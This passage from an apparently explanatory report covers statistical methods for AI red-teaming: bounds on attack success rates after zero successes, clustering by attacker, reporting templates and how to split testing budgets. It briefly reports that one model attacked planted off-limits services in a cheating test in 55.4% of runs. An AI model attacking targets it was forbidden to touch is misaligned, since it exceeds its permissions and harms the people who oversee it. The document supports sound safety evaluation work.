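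None of the ten attackers succeeded within 30 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of attackers in the population who would. An attacker's success rate per attempt can't exceed their chance of succeeding at least once in 30, so 26% is also an upper bound on the average success rate per attempt. This bound assumes only that the ten attackers are independent draws from the population of interest. It doesn't require an ICC or a beta distribution, so readers who doubt the assumed ICC can use it instead.

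### Why zeros can't reveal the ICC

An analyst can't estimate the ICC from 300 failures, because the outcomes don't vary. Using a beta-binomial model doesn't make it possible either. If the average success rate is zero, 300 failures are certain whatever the ICC, so an ICC of 0 and an ICC of 0.9 fit the data equally well.

The ICC must therefore come from another test, ideally one in which the same testers attacked a weaker model and sometimes succeeded. That ICC may be too high for the stronger model, because the correlation between outcomes tends to shrink as success becomes rarer. For example, if testers' skill has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the ICC is 0.35 when the average success rate is 20%, but about 0.13 when it is 1.4%. Using the higher value gives a higher, more cautious upper bound.

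Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attacks gave correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, but these are between two runs on the same behaviour, so they can't replace an estimate of the correlation between two attempts by the same person. Without a good estimate, a report can give the bound for several ICC values, as in the table above.

### How strong is the evidence from a clean result?

An upper bound describes which rates remain plausible. Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief that a model is too risky. Suppose the choice is between an acceptable harm rate pₛ and a higher, unacceptable rate pᵤ. After n independent attempts with no successes, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

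[(1 − pᵤ) ÷ (1 − pₛ)]^n.

Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. After 300 attempts with no successes, the factor is 0.22, so someone who began with even odds should think the lower rate more than four times as likely as the higher one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.86 and the result barely changes the odds. Clustering also weakens the evidence. In the first case, with ten attackers and an ICC of 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives a factor of 0.72 instead of 0.22.

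How small the factor should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, reaching that factor takes 915 independent attempts with no successes when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Kaur therefore concludes that no affordable benchmark can give strong evidence against very rare harms, but rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

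Kaur also argues that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. When comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts, no failures carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. We would expect about five failures at the 1% rate, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, but less strongly than no failures.

The calculation assumes that the test would expose an unsafe model. An attack that almost never works on any model will produce zeros whether the target is safe or not. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, which means running the same attack on a reference model known to have the weakness. If a whole campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A tester would need about 4,400 failed single prompts to get the same evidence if each prompt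 succeeds once in a thousand tries on an unsafe model and half as often on a safe one. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one does at 10%.

OpenAI's card describes a test of whether a model will cheat, which includes something close to a positive control. The testers gave the model very hard security problems and planted easier, off-limits targets in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can provoke the behaviour, so Astra's zero is stronger evidence than it would be alone. OpenAI warns that the test used only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks. If we treat the two services as a random sample, the result is still consistent with Astra attacking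 up to 78% of such services.

A test with no successes can't support any of these calculations without a count of independent observations. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. To turn that statement into a bound, a reader would need to know the number of independent testers or campaigns, how long they worked and how often the same people had jailbroken other models.

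### What a report would have to publish

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a clean result. Several of them follow from others by arithmetic, and some concern how well the test represents real use. A reader who wants to recompute the uncertainty in any attack success rate needs a shorter list:

- the unit, and the rule that turns several responses or attempts into one result
- the exact number of units and of successes
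- the number of attempts and successes for each combination of attacker, strategy and behaviour, under code names if necessary
- the number of responses to each prompt and of verdicts on each response
- whether attacks adapted, what attackers carried over between campaigns and when they stopped
- how the testers chose the prompts, and which ones they removed
- the judge's error rates on successful and failed attacks
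- for a clean result, the assumed ICC, where it came from and how often the same attack broke a vulnerable model.

Even when requests are independent, the uncertainty in a refusal rate depends on how many were tested. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% margin of error on Astra's rate would be about 4 percentage points with 200 independent requests and about 1 point with 2,000. The margin could be much wider if the requests used only a few jailbreak techniques.

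Kaur's template needs three corrections. It allows testers to estimate the ICC from the run, which is impossible when nothing succeeded. For the bound that allows for clustering, it accepts either a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations, but generalised estimating equations give a zero-width interval when every outcome is zero. It also uses m for the number of responses per prompt, then divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. If the trials are prompts, collecting more responses per prompt reduces the effective sample size. For Claude 2, with an ICC of 0.5, 328 prompts would give an effective sample size of only 109. The division should start from the 1,640 responses, which gives 547.

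Kaur also reviewed nine disclosures by AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures described the clustering. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covers models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4, so it isn't evidence about safety reports from late 2026. Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and recommends more independent evaluation, which security companies sell. This possible conflict of interest matters more for the review and the recommendations than for the formulas, which anyone can check.

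### Can developers publish the log safely?

Developers have good reasons not to publish every attempt. A log of successful attacks would contain working jailbreaks, and the responses might include the dangerous information that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Publishing even failed prompts can spoil a test, because developers may train on them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for that reason.

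None of the calculations in this section uses the text of a prompt or response. To calculate a clustered standard error, a reader needs only the number of attempts and successes for each attacker. Two-way clustering also requires those numbers for each behaviour and each attacker–behaviour pair. A multilevel model requires one row per combination of attacker, strategy, behaviour and target, and survival analysis also requires the order of the attempts. Random codes can replace names in all of these data.

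Some risk remains even with codes. In a competition with a public leaderboard, a reader might identify entrants from their success counts. A table that shows many successes in one small category of harm could also help attackers find a weakness. The developer can merge small categories, delay publication until it has fixed the weakness, or give the full log to an outside evaluator who publishes the clustered interval. The last option requires readers to trust the evaluator, but they would at least learn how many independent attackers and behaviours the result is based on.

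The objection is weaker when the log contains no successful attacks. In the example of ten attackers, the developer could publish the whole table of results in one sentence: each of ten people made 30 attempts, and none succeeded.

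## How should a testing budget be divided among attackers, behaviours and attempts?

Three hundred attempts could come from ten people making 30 each or from 60 people making five each. If attackers differ in skill, the 60 people give a more precise estimate of the attack success rate, but they cost more to recruit. To choose between such plans, a team needs to know how much each source of variation adds to the standard error and how much it would cost to reduce that contribution.

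### The variance of a crossed design

Suppose A attackers each make m attempts at each of B behaviours, and the team wants to generalise to other attackers and other behaviours. Then

variance of the ASR = attacker variance ÷ A + behaviour variance ÷ B + interaction variance ÷ AB + residual variance ÷ ABm.

The interaction variance is large if particular attackers do unusually well or badly on particular behaviours. The residual variance comes from chance differences between repeated attempts by one attacker at one behaviour. Only the residual term contains m, so adding more repeated attempts can't reduce the other three terms.

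The table assumes an ASR of 30%, which gives single attempts a variance of 0.21. It also assumes that attackers account for 20% of that variance, behaviours for 30%, their interaction for 10% and the residual for 40%.

| Attackers | Behaviours | Attempts at each behaviour | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 200 | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7 points |
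| 10 | 20 | 50 | 10,000 | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 400 | 7.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 points |

Adding 200 attempts by ten new people lowers the standard error by 1.5 points, but having the original ten people make fifty times as many attempts barely changes it. If the behaviours are a fixed list, the standard error has no behaviour term, and the number of attackers matters even more.

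*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Qiu used pilot data from 15 other questions to predict the ratio between the two standard deviations on new questions. The typical prediction was 3.49 and the typical measured ratio was 3.52, although single predictions missed by up to 16%. The ordinary design effect gave only 2.77, because it ignores that the 100-template test used much of a finite pool of templates, which made its scores steadier.

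### The best number of attempts per attacker

Let c be the cost of recruiting an attacker and s the cost of one attempt. G attackers who make m attempts each cost G × (c + ms), and the design effect gives

variance of the ASR = (σ² ÷ G) × [ICC + (1 − ICC) ÷ m].

With a fixed budget, G is the budget divided by (c + ms), so the best m minimises

(c + ms) × [ICC + (1 − ICC) ÷ m].

Multiplying this out gives two terms without m, a term ms × ICC that grows with m, and a term c × (1 − ICC) ÷ m that shrinks. The sum is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which happens at

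best m = √[ (c ÷ s) × (1 − ICC) ÷ ICC ].

If an attacker costs $200, an attempt costs $5 and the ICC is 0.2, the best m is √(40 × 4), or about 13. The formula doesn't include the budget, so a team with twice the money should recruit twice as many attackers and still ask each for 13 attempts. The table shows what $10,600 buys if every attempt targets a different behaviour.

| Attempts per attacker | Attackers | Total attempts | Standard error |
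|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 47 | 235 | 4.0 points |
| 13 | 40 | 520 | 3.7 points |
| 25 | 32 | 800 | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 23 | 1,150 | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 8 | 1,600 | 7.3 points |

Anything from five to 25 attempts is nearly as good as 13, so a rough guess at the ICC is enough. If the true ICC were 0.1 or 0.4, planning for 13 attempts would make the standard error less than 2% larger than the best possible. Medical studies also lose little by missing the optimum slightly. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which each patient costs 60 and each measurement 10. The optimum by the formula is 3.7 measurements per patient, and the whole study costs 8,400 with four, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one.

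People may not be able to make 13 good attempts in a session. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues found the work demanding and needed about 11 minutes per attempt. At that pace, 13 attempts would take well over two hours. If a second session costs extra or tired attackers do worse, the best number of attempts is below 13.

In an automated test, the behaviour takes the place of the attacker in the formula. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Even unlimited repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 ÷ ICC. This limit was only 1.34 for the typical model, because about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Repetition could therefore narrow the typical confidence interval by at most 14%. Five runs per problem would have been the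 best choice only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

When new prompts are free, the best plan is to collect one response per prompt, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows for a different measurement. An automated attack on a long list of behaviours is close to this case until the list runs out. Messing notes that only adding items brings no further progress after that. Extra templates or attacking models would then usually help more than repeats. But testers still need some repeats to estimate the ICC, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

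### Which behaviours should each attacker try?

With 40 attackers and 13 attempts each, the standard error depends on how many behaviours the group covers. The table uses the same assumed variances as before.

| Assignment | Behaviours covered | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries the same 13 | 13 | 7.8 points |
| Four groups of ten people, with 13 behaviours per group | 52 | 5.0 points |
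| Everyone tries a different 13 | 520 | 3.7 points |

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that giving each participant different items always yields more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones, if the number of responses per person stays the same. When hundreds of items aren't available, they recommend dividing participants into groups and giving each group its own set of items. In red teaming, this also lets the analyst separate a behaviour's difficulty from the attackers' skill, because several people try each behaviour.

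### Comparing two target models

If every attacker tries every behaviour on both models, shared skill and difficulty largely cancel out. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences in the gap itself:

variance of the gap = variance of attackers' gaps ÷ A + variance of behaviours' gaps ÷ B + variance of pairs' gaps ÷ AB + 2 × residual variance ÷ ABm.

An attacker's gap is the difference between that person's success rates on the two models. A pair is one attacker with one behaviour. The table compares three ways to use 20 attackers, 20 behaviours and 800 attempts. The calculations use the earlier variances for each model and assume that attackers' success rates on the two models have a correlation of 0.75, as do the rates for behaviours and for pairs.

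| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Every attacker tries every behaviour on both models | 5.5 points |
| Every attacker tries half the behaviours on one model and half on the other, and the halves are swapped for half the attackers | 5.7 points |
| Ten attackers try every behaviour on one model, ten on the other | 10.3 points |

The last design assigns each attacker to one model, so one model may get the better ten attackers. The team would need about 120 attackers making 40 attempts each to match the 5.5 points of the fully paired design.

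When attackers are split between models, a comparison needs a minimum number of attackers, however many attempts each one makes. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) gives a formula for this minimum, with each attacker counted as a cluster. For example, a team might want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a ten-point gap between two models at the 5% level. With a variance of 0.21, an ICC of 0.2 on both models and a fixed list of behaviours, the team would need at least 132 attackers in total, even if each could make unlimited attempts.

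Copas and Hooper also show that the two sides don't always need equal numbers. The best split gives each side a share of the clusters proportional to the standard deviation between its clusters. If attackers' success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points on a weak model and five on a strong one, four fifths of the attackers should go to the weak model.

Even with pairing, a test with 20 behaviours and the variances above would have at most about 70% power to detect a ten-point gap, however many attackers took part, because the gap still varies from one behaviour to another. Judd and colleagues point out that many psychologists overlook this limit. In one field, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

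### Learning and order effects

People who attack both models learn as they go. If everyone attacks X first and practice adds ten points to the success rate on the next model, Y will look ten points more vulnerable than it is. If a randomly chosen half of the attackers start with Y instead, practice adds five points to each model's average and doesn't change the difference between them.

Balancing the order in which attackers face models X and Y cancels out the effect of practice only if practice on each model helps equally against the other. In the prompt injection competition, attacks that had broken the most robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much rarer. Suppose practice on a robust Y adds 20 points to the success rate against X, while practice on X adds nothing against Y. If half the attackers start with each model, the measured success rate against X will be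 ten points too high.

The design that swaps halves of the list reduces this carryover with little loss of precision, because no attacker tries the same behaviour on both models. An attacker can still reuse a general trick on the second model. The safest check is to compare the models using only the results from each attacker's first model, although this makes the test a split design, which has a larger standard error. Automated attacks avoid the problem if the program starts afresh for each model.

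### How many behaviours does a comparison need?

For a single automated attack, Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of behaviours needed for a paired comparison. Let δ be the smallest gap that the team wants to detect, and let K be the number of attempts at each behaviour on each model. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ω² + (σ²_X + σ²_Y) ÷ K] ÷ δ².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The terms σ²_X and σ²_Y are each model's variance between repeated attempts at the same behaviour, averaged over behaviours. The term ω² is the variance across behaviours of the true gap between the two models. It equals the sum of the two models' variances between behaviours, minus twice their covariance.

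Assume that each model has a variance of 0.084 between behaviours and 0.126 within them, and that the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across behaviours. Then ω² is 0.084 + 0.084 − 2 × 0.042 = 0.084. To detect a ten-point gap with one attempt per model, the team needs

n = 7.85 × (0.084 + 0.252) ÷ 0.01 = 264 behaviours.

With five attempts per behaviour, the number of behaviours needed falls to 106, and with unlimited attempts it falls to 66. Making five attempts instead of one saves 158 behaviours but raises the total number of attempts from 528 to 1,060, so it is worthwhile only if behaviours take a lot of work to write. Without pairing, the team would need 330 separate behaviours for each model, with one attempt at each.

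Miller's example shows the same limit. With 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By his formula, unlimited answers per question would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

### Finding power by simulation

These formulas don't cover unequal numbers of attempts, rare successes or a multilevel analysis with few attackers. In those cases, a team can simulate the test before running it. *power analyses*, a tutorial for the statistical language R, describes four steps: create the design, simulate the data, fit the model, and repeat the simulation and fitting many times to count how often the effect is detected.

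The pseudocode below applies these steps to a test in which every attacker tries every behaviour on models X and Y. All the numbers are assumed values on the log-odds scale, and they give average success rates of about 30% on X and 20% on Y.

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    for each attacker i:
        skill[i]      = random normal, mean 0, SD 1.0
        skill_gap[i]  = random normal, mean 0, SD 0.5
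    for each behaviour k:
        ease[k]       = random normal, mean 0, SD 1.5
        ease_gap[k]   = random normal, mean 0, SD 1.0
    for each attacker i, behaviour k, target T (X = 0, Y = 1), attempt:
        L = -1.3 + skill[i] + ease[k]
            + T * (-1.0 + skill_gap[i] + ease_gap[k])
        success = 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-L)), else 0
    fit the planned multilevel model to the simulated log
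    record whether the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero

power = share of repeats in which the interval excluded zero
```

The two gap terms are random slopes. Leaving them out, as the mixed model in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* does, would overestimate the power. Chandrahas's software library can simulate power with a single setting for the difficulty that two models share, which he describes as a simplification. The simulation has no separate term for attackers.

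With 1,000 repeats, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The team should also run the simulation with the average gap set to zero. If the interval then excludes zero much more than 5% of the time, the planned analysis is unreliable with so few attackers or behaviours. The team should still count repeats in which the software fails to fit the model, since the real analysis could fail in the same way.

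The assumed standard deviations should come from earlier tests where possible. On a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary when the tasks came from only a few repositories. The predictions were within 3% for tests with two or more repositories, and results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as results from ten. Individual systems varied much more. For red teams, this suggests using logs from earlier models, then repeating the simulation with smaller and larger standard deviations. Copas and Hooper advise choosing a design with enough power across the whole plausible range.

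A team that plans to report a Top-1 of K rate should simulate that rate directly. When Qiu scored the maths problems by whether any of 16 tries succeeded, the ordinary design effect predicted that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 1.89, but the actual factor was 2.39.

### When the aim is to find a flaw

Chouldechova and colleagues note that people traditionally used red teaming to find a system's weaknesses, and more recently to measure rates. The two aims call for dividing the budget differently. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 2% chance of breaking a model on each attempt, and the rest have no chance. The table shows the chance that a team with the same $10,600 finds at least one successful attack.

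| Attempts per attacker | Attackers recruited at random | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 40 | 61% |
| 50 | 23 | 78% |
| 100 | 15 | 74% |
| 200 | 8 | 56% |

The best plan for the search has each person make about four times as many attempts as the best plan for estimating a rate. Knowing who the strong attackers are helps even more. One person known to be in the capable tenth would have a 98% chance of success within 200 attempts, at a cost of $1,200. A developer could learn almost nothing about the average attacker from that person's success rate, but doesn't need the average to fix the flaw.

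A third aim is to estimate every behaviour's success rate well enough that no estimate is badly wrong. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies a similar problem for scores from a language-model judge. Its method repeatedly estimates how much each item's scores vary and sends more queries to the items that vary most. In red-teaming, a behaviour that attacks elicit half the time needs about five times as many attempts as one they elicit 5% of the time to get the same standard error. To get an overall rate, the team should then average the behaviours' rates, because dividing all successes by all attempts would give the most variable behaviours too much weight.

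A team that wants both a success rate and a list of flaws can split its budget. Randomly assigned attackers first make a fixed number of attempts, and the team calculates the rate from these. The most successful attackers then search freely for flaws. Attempts from the free search should not count towards the rate, because the team chose those attackers for their success.
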